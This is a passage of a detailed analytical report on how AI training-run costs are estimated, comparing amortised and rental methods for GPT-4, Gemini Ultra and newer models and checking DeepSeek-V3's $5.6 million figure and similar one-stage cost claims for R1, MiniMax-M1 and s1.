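Costs estimated from rental prices grew at almost the same rate, 2.5 times a year, but were about twice as high on average. The choice of method therefore affects the figure for any one model much more than it affects the trend.

The most expensive runs in the study were GPT-4 at $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. The GPT-4 figure is easy to reproduce from the leaked cluster of about 25,000 A100 chips running for about 95 days:

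1. An A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020. Cottier and colleagues multiply this by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network, which gives about $31,000 per chip and $770 million for the cluster. Their own figure is $800 million.
2. OpenAI finished training in August 2022, so the run began about 1.75 years after the chips became available. By then an $800 million cluster was worth about $455 million.
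3. Over 95 days, the cluster lost about 8.4% of that value, or $38 million.
4. Energy makes up 9% of the total on average with this method, which brings the cost to about $42 million.

The 1.23 comes from an estimate that networking equipment makes up 19% of the price of a cluster. If the servers are the other 81%, the whole cluster costs 1 / 0.81 times as much as they do.

The resulting cost estimates are very uncertain. Cottier and colleagues put the 90% interval for a model trained on GPUs at 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. For a model trained on Google's chips, the interval is 0.2 to 5 times the estimate, or $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra.

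Reported costs were available for only two models to compare with the estimates. Meta's log for OPT-175B gives 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental estimate was $1.5 million and the amortised estimate $0.7 million. For BLOOM, a model from an international research project, dividing the project's €3 million grant according to electricity use assigned about $1.2 million to the final run. The amortised estimate of $0.8 million was closer to this than the rental estimate of $2 million. Two cases are too few to show which method is better, but the amortised estimate was too low in both.

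#### Hardware, staff and energy

On average, chips made up 44% of the cost of a final training run in the study, other server components 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost, including experiments and staff, of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

| Part of development cost | With staff share awards | Without share awards |
|---|---|---|
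| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| R&D staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

The staff share is the weakest part of this breakdown. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors named in each paper and assumed that for most models a typical contributor spent about 20% of their time on the project. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, 49%, partly because its paper names 941 people, compared with 284 for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues also assumed development took about 2.2 times as much compute as the final run, well below the 5.6 that Ai2 later measured for Olmo 3. A higher multiple would increase the hardware share and reduce the staff share.

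### Competing figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

Most headlines use higher figures from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). ZDNET's *Gen AI training costs soar yet risks are poorly measured* quotes the 2024 edition, which gave $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* gives $79 million and $192 million, and the difference probably comes from adjusting for inflation.

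| What the figure covers | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortised hardware and energy | $40 million | $30 million |
| Final run, rental price | $79 million | $192 million |
| Hardware for the final run and experiments, amortised | $90 million | Not stated |
| Purchase of the cluster | $800 million | Not stated |
| Remark by OpenAI's chief executive | Over $100 million | None |

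Epoch AI worked on both sets of estimates for the final runs, so neither is an independent check on the other. The estimates differ because they assume different costs per GPU-hour. If GPT-4 took 57 million GPU-hours, the amortised figure works out to $0.70 per hour and the rental figure to $1.39.

The gap for Gemini Ultra is more than sixfold because Google trained the model on its own TPUs, which it designs but does not sell, so Cottier and colleagues had no purchase price to use. They estimated that each TPU of the version used for Gemini Ultra cost about $2,200 to manufacture and that a GPU of similar performance would have cost about $12,100. They used the geometric mean of the two figures, about $5,200. They also calculated that the chips lost more than half their value in the two years between when Google announced them and when training began.

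These two choices can explain most of the gap. Pricing the TPUs like equivalent GPUs would raise the $30 million to roughly $65 million, and also ignoring their age would roughly double that, to around $125 million. The remaining difference from $192 million could be the profit and running costs included in a cloud provider's price. Google didn't pay that price, so $192 million is a better estimate of what an outside customer would have paid than of what Google spent.

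#### Sam Altman's remark

In April 2023, someone at an MIT event asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. Kundu reports in *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that Altman said it had cost more and did not elaborate. The 2025 AI Index mentions the remark on the page before its own estimate of $79 million but doesn't explain the difference.

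Altman's higher figure would be easy to explain if it covered all of GPT-4's development. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for that development cost $90 million. If hardware was 47 to 64% of the total, development cost about $140 million to $190 million including staff, which is consistent with Altman's answer. But his answer could also refer to the final run alone, at the price OpenAI paid for Microsoft's cloud. In that case, OpenAI would have had to pay at least about $1.75 per A100-hour, and $1.75 is only 26% above the rate implied by the AI Index.

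Nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft knows that price, or whether Altman was counting experiments and salaries, so his remark can't show that either estimate is wrong. Estimates tend to agree better for models whose compute has been published. For GPT-3, *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) cites a figure of over $4.6 million from the cloud provider Lambda, and the AI Index gives about $4 million.

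### What changes the price

#### Rental prices and discounts

The price of an H100-hour depends on the date and the contract. SemiAnalysis found that the one-year contract price rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as demand for running AI models grew. In October 2026, IntuitionLabs found higher advertised prices of $3.99 at Lambda and Runpod and $6.88 for Amazon's on-demand service. At these prices, the hypothetical run could cost from $1.7 million to $6.9 million.

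Large developers rarely pay the advertised price. SemiAnalysis reports that customers and providers negotiate most rentals privately, and that AI labs dominate the market for four- to five-year contracts. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes and found that actual prices could be much lower than the public ones. They therefore based their rental estimates on the advertised price for a three-year commitment, even when a run lasted only a few months.

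The assumed price per GPU-hour can change a cost estimate substantially. The 2025 AI Index estimates that Llama 3.1 405B cost $170 million to train. Dividing that by the 30.84 million GPU-hours that Meta published gives about $5.50 per GPU-hour. At $2 per GPU-hour, the same run would cost about $62 million.

#### Depreciation

The amortised cost depends on how quickly chips lose their value, which is disputed. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spread the cost of their hardware over roughly five or six years in their accounts, while critics argue the useful life is much shorter. National Law Review reports that in 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate of useful life for some servers, while Meta lengthened its own. The investor Michael Burry argues for two to three years, and Nvidia says its customers use four to six.

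If the owner spreads the purchase price evenly over the life of the chips, the hardware for the invented run costs:

| Assumed life of the chips | Hardware cost of the run |
|---|---|
| 2 years | $3.9 million |
| 3 years | $2.6 million |
| 4 years | $2.0 million |
| 6 years | $1.3 million |

The Cottier method is less sensitive to the assumed depreciation rate when the chips are already old. With faster depreciation, each month of training uses up a larger share of the chips' value, but the chips were also worth less when training began. Raising the rate from 0.14 to 0.18 orders of magnitude per year increased the study's cost estimates by 10% on average, and lowering it to 0.10 reduced them by 15%.

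Recent rental prices suggest that some chips have held their value better than the study assumed. At the study's depreciation rate, an H100 would be worth only 38% of its original price after three years, but SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the same price they had agreed two or three years earlier. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median on-demand price between October 2024 and November 2026 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for a group of chips released from 2020 to 2023, including the H100, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older ones. These medians are only a rough guide because the providers and chips listed changed. A shortage may also be keeping old chips valuable, in which case their prices could fall quickly once it ends.

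#### Idle time

The amortised and rental methods both usually include only the hours a run used. But an owned chip also loses value while idle, and a company with a long rental contract pays for every hour. If the hypothetical cluster sat idle for 30% of the year, each hour of use would have to cover 1.43 hours of depreciation, and the amortised hardware cost would rise from $2.5 million to $3.6 million. Low utilisation during training is a separate issue and is already reflected in a higher number of GPU-hours.

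Idle time can also make owning a cluster a bad choice for a small developer. If the developer bought the cluster for this one run and could not resell or reuse it, the run would have cost the full $69 million.

#### Buildings and finance

Cottier and colleagues left out the data centre itself and the interest on money borrowed to buy the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $14 billion for buildings, power equipment and other things besides computing hardware. These last longer than chips, so a smaller share of their price has to be recovered each year. Including the cost of capital, the owner of a one-gigawatt site in Epoch AI's model has to recover 24% of the price of the servers each year but only 13% of the price of the buildings. At those rates, the $14 billion adds about 25% to the yearly cost of the hardware.

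### More recent estimates

The 2024 estimates are out of date, but few newer ones exist. The research and development chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has no section on training costs.

Epoch AI's $490 million cost figure for Grok 4 is about twelve times its amortised figure for GPT-4. Renting was less than twice as expensive as owning for the Grok 4 run because the assumed rent was only about $2 per H100-hour, compared with the roughly $5.50 implied by the AI Index figure for Llama 3.1.

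If costs had kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year from GPT-4's $40 million, the most expensive run would have reached about $740 million by July 2026 and $1 billion around the start of 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the record was only about ten times GPT-4's cost, after inflation. But the chart includes only models with a cost estimate, so it could easily miss a more expensive run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July 2024 that runs costing around $1 billion were already under way, though, as with Altman's remark, it is unclear what he was counting.

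If training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 10²⁷ FLOP on Blackwell chips at 40% utilisation, it used about 280 million GPU-hours. In Epoch AI's model, owning and running a data centre full of such chips costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year. SemiAnalysis says that 50 megawatts can power about 24,000 similar chips, so each chip costs about $2 per hour if it is never idle. As a rough estimate, the training run would then have cost $560 million. This rises to about $860 million if the chips are assumed to last three years, and falls to about $460 million if they are assumed to last seven.

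Sarı's median on-demand price for the newest group of chips was $5.45 per hour in November 2026. At that price, training GPT-6 Astra would have cost $1.5 billion. OpenAI almost certainly pays less, but a reporter using this price could call GPT-6 Astra a billion-dollar training run, while one using the cost of ownership could put its cost only slightly above Grok 4's.

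## DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, checked step by step

In December 2024, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. It put the cost of training at $5.576 million. DeepSeek presented this only as the cost of one training run, and it holds up well as an estimate of that, but within weeks people were quoting it as the cost of everything DeepSeek had done.

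### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek (2024) split the chip time into three stages. It priced all of them at an assumed rent of $2 per hour for an H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the text length to 128,000 tokens | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
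| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The arithmetic is correct. On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s, the total comes to about 57 days. Directly after the total, DeepSeek added that it covers only the official training of V3, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". The nine cost layers used earlier for Olmo 3 and MiniMax look like this for V3:

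| Layer | DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million |
|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | Included |
| Post-training | Included |
| Failed and restarted runs | DeepSeek reports no rollbacks in the final run; earlier attempts unstated |
| Ablations and scaling experiments | Excluded |
| Earlier models | Excluded |
| Synthetic data generation | Unstated |
| Data purchase | Excluded |
| Staff | Excluded |
| Chips and buildings owned | Replaced by an assumed rent |

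Producing the synthetic data may have taken more compute than the 5,000 GPU-hours reported for post-training. DeepSeek used an internal version of its reasoning model, R1, to write solutions to maths, coding and logic problems. It then trained specialist models on those solutions and with reinforcement learning, and used the specialists to produce training examples for V3. The 5,000 GPU-hours equal less than two and a half hours on the full cluster, which seems too little to cover training the specialists as well as V3's own post-training.

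### Recomputing the run

The architecture-based formula needs only the active parameters and the tokens:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing by the pretraining time gives the average speed of each chip:

3.3 × 10²⁴ / (2,664,000 × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

That is about 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak, or 17% of its 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of the large multiplications in 8-bit and kept attention and a few other operations in higher precision, so the right peak for comparison lies between the two.

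The 17% figure is low partly because 6ND leaves out some of the computation. V3's attention layers are unusually wide, so attention adds about 14% to the compute even with texts of 4,096 tokens. A small extra module that learns to predict one token further ahead adds about 4%. Including both raises the count to about 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 41% of the 16-bit peak and 20% of the 8-bit peak.

Communication between chips helps explain why 8-bit training wasn't faster. V3's experts are on different chips, and sending tokens between them would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek ran the two at the same time, but this occupied 20 of each chip's 132 processing units.

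V3's figures look ordinary next to other developers'. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the training hours of several open models, including Apertus-70B, a dense model trained on H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as V3's H800s. The next table applies 6ND to Apertus-70B and Llama 3.1 405B.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
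| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.66 million | 34.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 30.84 million | 34.5% |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | About 15 trillion | About 6 million | About 30% |

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) contrasts V3's 2.8 million GPU-hours with Llama's 30.8 million as evidence of better algorithms. As the table shows, Llama needed 11.5 times as many FLOP and 11.6 times as many GPU-hours, so DeepSeek's chips did about the same amount of useful work per hour as Meta's. V3 was cheap because it uses few parameters per token. DeepSeek's achievement was making such a model as good as Llama, and the cost figure doesn't depend on getting unusual speed from the chips.

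The text-extension stage allows a second check, but 6ND alone gives too low an estimate there because it leaves out attention. DeepSeek trained for 1,000 steps on texts of about 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 on texts of about 128,000, with 63 million tokens in each step. At the pretraining pace, those 126 billion tokens would have taken about 23,000 GPU-hours, a fifth of the 119,000 that DeepSeek reported. But with the longest texts, attention takes more than four times as much computation as 6ND counts. Including it brings the stage to about 10²³ FLOP. Over the reported GPU-hours, that is about 25% of the chips' 16-bit peak, a plausible rate that makes it less likely the figures were invented.

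### What the check can't show

This check shows that DeepSeek's reported token count and GPU-hours are consistent with each other, but not that either is accurate, because DeepSeek supplied both. If it had trained on 29.6 trillion tokens for 5.3 million GPU-hours and halved both numbers in its report, the calculation would give the same utilisation.

Anyone can check the parameter count, because DeepSeek published the model. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei takes the $6 million at face value, though he also points out that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of training tokens.

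DeepSeek's figures imply a training speed of about 1,540 tokens per second on each chip. Another laboratory with enough H800s could also test this by training a model of the same design for an hour and comparing the speed. The test would show whether the claimed hours were enough for the claimed tokens, but not how many tokens DeepSeek used.

To get around the problem, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) replaces DeepSeek's token count with a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens for V3's 671 billion parameters. The result is 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, and the paper calls the agreement with DeepSeek's figures "remarkably good". This is weak support because the rule comes from dense models, where every parameter is active, and developers often ignore it. For Llama 3.1 405B, it would give 8.1 trillion tokens, about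 half of what Meta used.

DeepSeek may have calculated the pretraining total instead of reading it from a log. It gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly the reported 2,664,000 GPU-hours. If DeepSeek did calculate it this way, the total may omit time lost to broken chips and restarts. A loss of 10%, the highest consistent with Meta's description of its Llama run, would add about $0.6 million.

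### The $2 rent

Data Center Dynamics pointed out that DeepSeek didn't rent the servers, so nobody paid the $5.576 million. The figure is still a reasonable price for the chip time, which would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million at the $1.50 to $3 per hour that Denain and Wu used for other Chinese developers' H800s.

The cost to an owner is similar. The hypothetical H200 run in the previous section cost about $1.90 to $2.60 per GPU-hour in lost chip value and energy. At those rates, V3's hours would cost $5.3 million to $7.2 million, and probably less, since H800s are older and communicate more slowly. Buying 2,048 H200s with their servers and network would cost about $140 million, so a company without access to a cluster can't treat $5.6 million as the full budget for training a similar model.

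### What the excluded experiments cost

DeepSeek described some of its ablations in enough detail to calculate their compute. It tested three design choices (predicting an extra token, a new way of balancing work between experts, and 8-bit training) by training pairs of models with and without each one, at two sizes. The small models had 2.4 billion active parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. The large ones had about 21 billion active parameters and trained on 540 to 900 billion tokens. Another small model, which used a different 8-bit scheme, failed after about 300 billion tokens.

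These ablation runs used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND estimate, or slightly less if some of the comparisons shared a model. That is 19% of V3's pretraining compute and would cost about $1 million at the same speed and GPU rental price. DeepSeek-V2, the earlier model whose attention and expert designs V3 reuses, took another 10²⁴ FLOP. Together, the ablations and V2 used about half as much compute as V3's pretraining, and outsiders can't calculate the compute for the rest of the earlier work.

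In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the Olmo models at Ai2, estimated from experience that DeepSeek's pretraining experiments had probably taken 2 to 4 times the compute in its report. At $2 per GPU-hour, the experiments would have cost $11 million to $22 million on top of the final run.

Lambert's estimate was a guess, but Ai2's later measurements for Olmo 3 support it. Ai2's pretraining experiments used 2.2 times as many GPU-hours as the final pretraining run, and the ratio rises to 3.9 with midtraining included. Lambert's experience came from Ai2, so the match is better evidence that he judged Ai2's methods well than that his estimate fits DeepSeek, which may have used relatively more or less compute on experiments.

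Lambert wrote that the cited numbers were "not yet true". He later added that he was criticizing the public reaction, since DeepSeek had said that its figures didn't cover all the costs.

### From one run to "the cost of DeepSeek"

Specialists were already arguing about the number around New Year. It reached everyone else in late January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, which adds a large reinforcement learning stage to V3. The original R1 paper gave no compute or hardware, so the V3 figure filled the gap. 404 Media, for example, wrote that R1's true cost was almost certainly much higher than "DeepSeek's paper claims", although the paper with the cost was about V3. (DeepSeek published a separate and much smaller figure for R1's own training later that year.)

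Investors concluded that AI companies might need far fewer chips than they had assumed. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in one day, and Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, reports that technology stocks were down $1 trillion at one point. The sell-off shows that many people believed the broad reading of the number, but not whether that reading was right.

The most misleading comparison was between DeepSeek's $6 million and the billions that US companies spend. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, about 900 times V3's figure, but that paid for all of the company's experiments and models. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o's final training run implies a cost of $14 million to $70 million, which is 2.5 to 13 times V3's.

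The error has persisted since the news story. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), an academic survey, lists V3's $5–6 million alongside "approximately $100M" for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is well above Epoch AI's range for that model's final training run and resembles the figure in Sam Altman's remark about GPT-4, a different model.

More than a year after the original report, Gordon wrote in Fortune that DeepSeek trained V3 on "$5.6 million worth of processors". At $30,000 each, that sum would buy about 190 H100s, which would take more than a year and a half to train V3.

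*DeepResearchEval* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, presents a case in which a language model checked the statement that V3 took "2,788M" GPU-hours. The model correctly identified this number as a thousand times too high, but wrongly described the $5.6 million as a community estimate that didn't appear in DeepSeek's paper. The paper's first table gives this cost. The human reviewer marked the whole answer as right.

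### DeepSeek's chips

The most detailed challenge was *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which the research firm SemiAnalysis published on 31 January 2025. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, H800 and H20. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, and the two companies used them for trading, serving customers, research and training. Patel and colleagues estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and operating them cost $944 million, and were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history.

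They called the $6 million headline wrong, and compared it to treating one line of a product's bill of materials as the price of the product. The comparison is fair, but they wrongly described the figure as the cost of pretraining alone, when it also includes the other two stages. This hardly matters for V3, since pretraining is 96% of the total.

#### Three versions of 50,000

*DeepSeek*, an article on the German technology site heise, breaks down SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's chips into 50,000 Hopper chips (10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s) and 10,000 older A100s. An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's peak speed, so the 50,000 Hopper chips are equivalent to about 24,500 H100s for training.

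Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which would be twice as much computing power. heise suggests that he had confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation. Amodei made the same mistake in interviews and corrected it in a footnote. Lambert instead gave the upper estimate as 50,000 "A100 equivalent", which would be only about 16,000 H100s.

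Amodei guessed that DeepSeek's fleet was within a factor of two or three of those of the major US laboratories, and concluded that its total spending was "not vastly different" from theirs. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024. That is nearly eight times DeepSeek's fleet if every DeepSeek chip counts as an H100, and about sixteen times if the H20s are weighted by their computing performance.

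Lambert's own estimate of company spending has a similar weakness. He thought DeepSeek's yearly operating costs were closer to $500 million than $5.5 million, partly because its chips had probably cost over $1 billion at $30,000 per H100. But $1 billion would buy about 33,000 H100s, twice as many as his highest figure for the fleet. He warned that he knew little about business costs in China. Yearly spending in the hundreds of millions is still plausible, given SemiAnalysis's numbers.

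#### Is the fleet evidence against the cost of the run?

A company's chip fleet can contradict a reported training run only if it is too small to have done the work. A fleet of 50,000 chips would therefore give little reason to doubt DeepSeek's figure. The 2,048 chips DeepSeek says it used are 4% of that total. OpenAI used about a tenth of its 2024 computing capacity to train GPT-4.5, and nobody considers this a reason to doubt the estimate for that run.

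The fleet makes a larger, hidden run possible. Suppose DeepSeek had used all 10,000 of its H800s for the same 54 days of pretraining. With V3's size and reported tokens, utilisation would have been 7%, which would be strange for a team that clearly uses its chips well. Reaching 35% would have required about 72 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as DeepSeek reports for the model it released in 2026. A run with twice the reported tokens and hours is harder to rule out than one with five times as many.

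Allegations about smuggled chips don't change the calculation much either. US officials have long claimed that DeepSeek relied on illegally obtained Nvidia chips, and SemiAnalysis's estimate includes 10,000 H100s, which the US never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls. If DeepSeek trained V3 on H100s, it would have had a legal reason to call them H800s. But the two chips have the same peak speed, so the FLOP would be identical and the hours similar.

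The fleet is better evidence of how much DeepSeek spent on everything else. V3's final run would have used only 1.6% of the GPU-hours that 20,000 H100s and H800s provide in a year. Some of the chips may have arrived late, and High-Flyer's trading and DeepSeek's customers used others. The remaining capacity could still have supported a great deal of research, probably costing more than the $11 million to $22 million that Lambert's multiple implies for V3's pretraining experiments alone. One example is the attention design that V3 took over from V2, which Patel and colleagues say took a whole team several months.

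### The comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Amodei compared V3's cost with that of one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead of a company's budget. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, while DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. He put Sonnet's training cost at a "few $10M's". If that means $20 million to $40 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 7 times as much as V3's reported $5.6 million.

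He argued that this was normal progress. By his estimate, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost 3 to 4 times less than Sonnet did. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about a factor of two in compute, which raised the expected saving to around eightfold. He therefore called V3 "on-trend at best".

The weak point is the factor of two, which Amodei, the head of a competitor, chose himself. In DeepSeek's own tests, Sonnet solved 50.8% of a set of real software problems and V3 solved 42.0%, but V3 scored 90.2% on a mathematics test where Sonnet scored 78.3%. If the models were equally good overall, the expected saving would be only three- to fourfold, and V3 would be on the trend or somewhat ahead of it. With Epoch AI's slower rate of threefold a year, V3 would be further ahead. Either way, the gap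 is far smaller than the hundredfold or thousandfold ratios in the headlines.

Amodei also had a policy interest, because he was arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China, which would have looked futile if DeepSeek had matched US companies for almost nothing. DeepSeek had an interest too. Lambert observed that a Chinese company under export controls would naturally want to show how much it could do with little. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

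Little of this dispute concerned the GPU-hours. Lambert and Amodei both worked with DeepSeek's number, and Patel and colleagues criticized its use as a total. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* mentions that some people doubted DeepSeek's training figures, but none of the main critics offered a different number of hours for the run.

### What DeepSeek has disclosed since

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026. The V4 report (DeepSeek, 2026) describes their design and training at length, but it has no table like the one that started the dispute and gives no GPU-hours, number of chips, rental price or cost.

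DeepSeek does give the inputs for 6ND for V4. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about three times the compute of V3's pretraining and just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If DeepSeek had trained V4-Pro on H800s at the same speed as V3, pretraining would have taken about 7.9 million GPU-hours and cost about $16 million at $2 per hour.

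That $16 million is only an illustration, and it is less reliable than the same calculation for V3 because 6ND for pretraining omits several things that added to the cost. Training was unstable, so DeepSeek had to go back to earlier saved versions of the models and repeat some work. One of its fixes slowed training by about 20% while it was on. Post-training was also far more elaborate than V3's. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then used more than ten of them as teachers for a single final model.

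The type of chip is also uncertain. Gordon reports that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors to train V4. The technical report mentions Ascend only as one of two platforms, along with Nvidia's, on which DeepSeek tested a method for speeding up communication between experts. It doesn't identify the chips used for training. Without knowing the chip type and the hours, nobody outside the company can apply the hardware-based method to V4.

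Investors seem to have lost interest in the question. According to Weijin Research's *DeepSeek-V4*, Nvidia's shares rose more than 4% the day V4 came out.

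## Other headline figures that described only one stage

In September 2025, eight months after the sell-off, DeepSeek published a cost for R1 itself, and many reporters took it for the cost of the whole model. The same thing has happened with other models whose developers started from an existing model and reported only the cost of the training they added. Readers made the opposite mistake with a 2019 estimate, taking the footprint of a whole series of experiments for that of training one model.

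### Reasoning models priced without their base

#### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses the same assumed rent of $2 per H800-hour as the V3 report.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek used R1-Zero, an earlier reasoning model, to write the first example answers for R1. The reported GPU-hours match the chip count and running time, since 512 chips running for 198 hours give 101,000 GPU-hours, and another 80 hours give 41,000. It isn't clear whether the total includes fine-tuning R1 on its 800,000 examples, but the difference would be small. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and one pass through them at V3's pretraining speed would take less than 800 GPU-hours.

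All of this training started from V3's base model, which had already taken chip time worth about $5.6 million. Adding that to the $294,000 for R1 gives about $5.9 million, or twenty times the R1 figure. The $294,000 also excludes DeepSeek's tests of its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used older A100 chips, and its payments to people who rewrote and checked example answers.

Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* presented the $294,000 as the cost of the model. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared it with Dario Amodei's projection that training a model could one day cost $100 billion, and concluded that DeepSeek had apparently refuted him. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gave $300,000 in the line under its headline, but explained in the article that this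 was in addition to about $6 million for the base model.

The Reuters report on CTV News didn't mention the cost of the base model. It compared the $294,000 with Sam Altman's remark that "foundational model training" had cost OpenAI much more than $100 million, although DeepSeek's figure leaves out foundational training. The report also gave the training time as 80 hours on 512 chips, or about 41,000 GPU-hours, which covers only the last training stage. Dividing $294,000 by that time gives more than $7 per GPU-hour, an implausibly high rent for an H800, which suggests that the cost and the time covered different things.

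#### MiniMax-M1

The abstract of *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the paper on MiniMax's reasoning model M1, gives $534,700 as the cost of renting 512 H800s for three weeks of reinforcement learning. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours at $2.07 each, which is plausible for that stage. Later, the paper attaches the same cost to "the complete training cycle". The surrounding text is about reinforcement learning, but quoting that phrase alone would make the figure sound like the cost of the whole model.

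Before the reinforcement learning, MiniMax trained an earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, on another 7.5 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned it on example answers. The model has 45.9 billion active parameters, so the extra pretraining took:

6 × 45.9 × 10⁹ × 7.5 × 10¹² ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The extra pretraining took more than 60% as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. If MiniMax got the same speed from its H800s as DeepSeek did, it would have cost about $3.3 million at $2 per GPU-hour, six times the published figure. The wider ranges of utilisation and GPU rental prices that Denain and Wu used for Chinese developers give a cost of $2.5 million to $12 million. The original training of MiniMax-Text-01 would add to that cost.

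M1's published cost also omits the experiments described in *MiniMax-01* (2025), the report on the base model, but this omission is much smaller. MiniMax compared three attention designs by training models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. Even if every model had used all 300 billion, these tests would have taken only about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 3% of the extra pretraining. MiniMax must have run many other experiments, since its cloud bill for training in the first nine months of 2025 was more than 260 times M1's published cost.

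#### s1

The most extreme example is s1, a reasoning model from Stanford, the University of Washington and other institutions. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports fine-tuning it for 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours. *Researchers Created an Open Rival to OpenAI's o1 'Reasoning' Model* (Bailey, 2025) quotes TechCrunch's report that Muennighoff could rent the necessary compute for about $20. Even at Amazon's late-2026 price of $6.88 per H100-hour, the run would cost less than $50.

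The cost in SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI’s o1-preview* (2025) is correct, but it covers only the further training of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model Alibaba had already trained. Epoch AI lists 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute for the 72-billion-parameter model in the same series. If the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on the same amount of text, it took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $5 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour.

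Test scores also show how much of s1's ability came from Qwen. Qwen already solved 84% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, and s1 solved 93%. On a harder competition, the score rose from 27% to 57%, partly because the researchers made s1 keep working when it would otherwise have stopped. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen could already reason and that their fine-tuning only activated this ability.

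The reported 7 GPU-hours exclude the computation used to prepare the training data. Google's Gemini wrote solutions to 59,000 questions, from which the researchers picked 1,000 for training. To choose them, they tested two Qwen models on the questions and used Anthropic's Claude to grade the answers.

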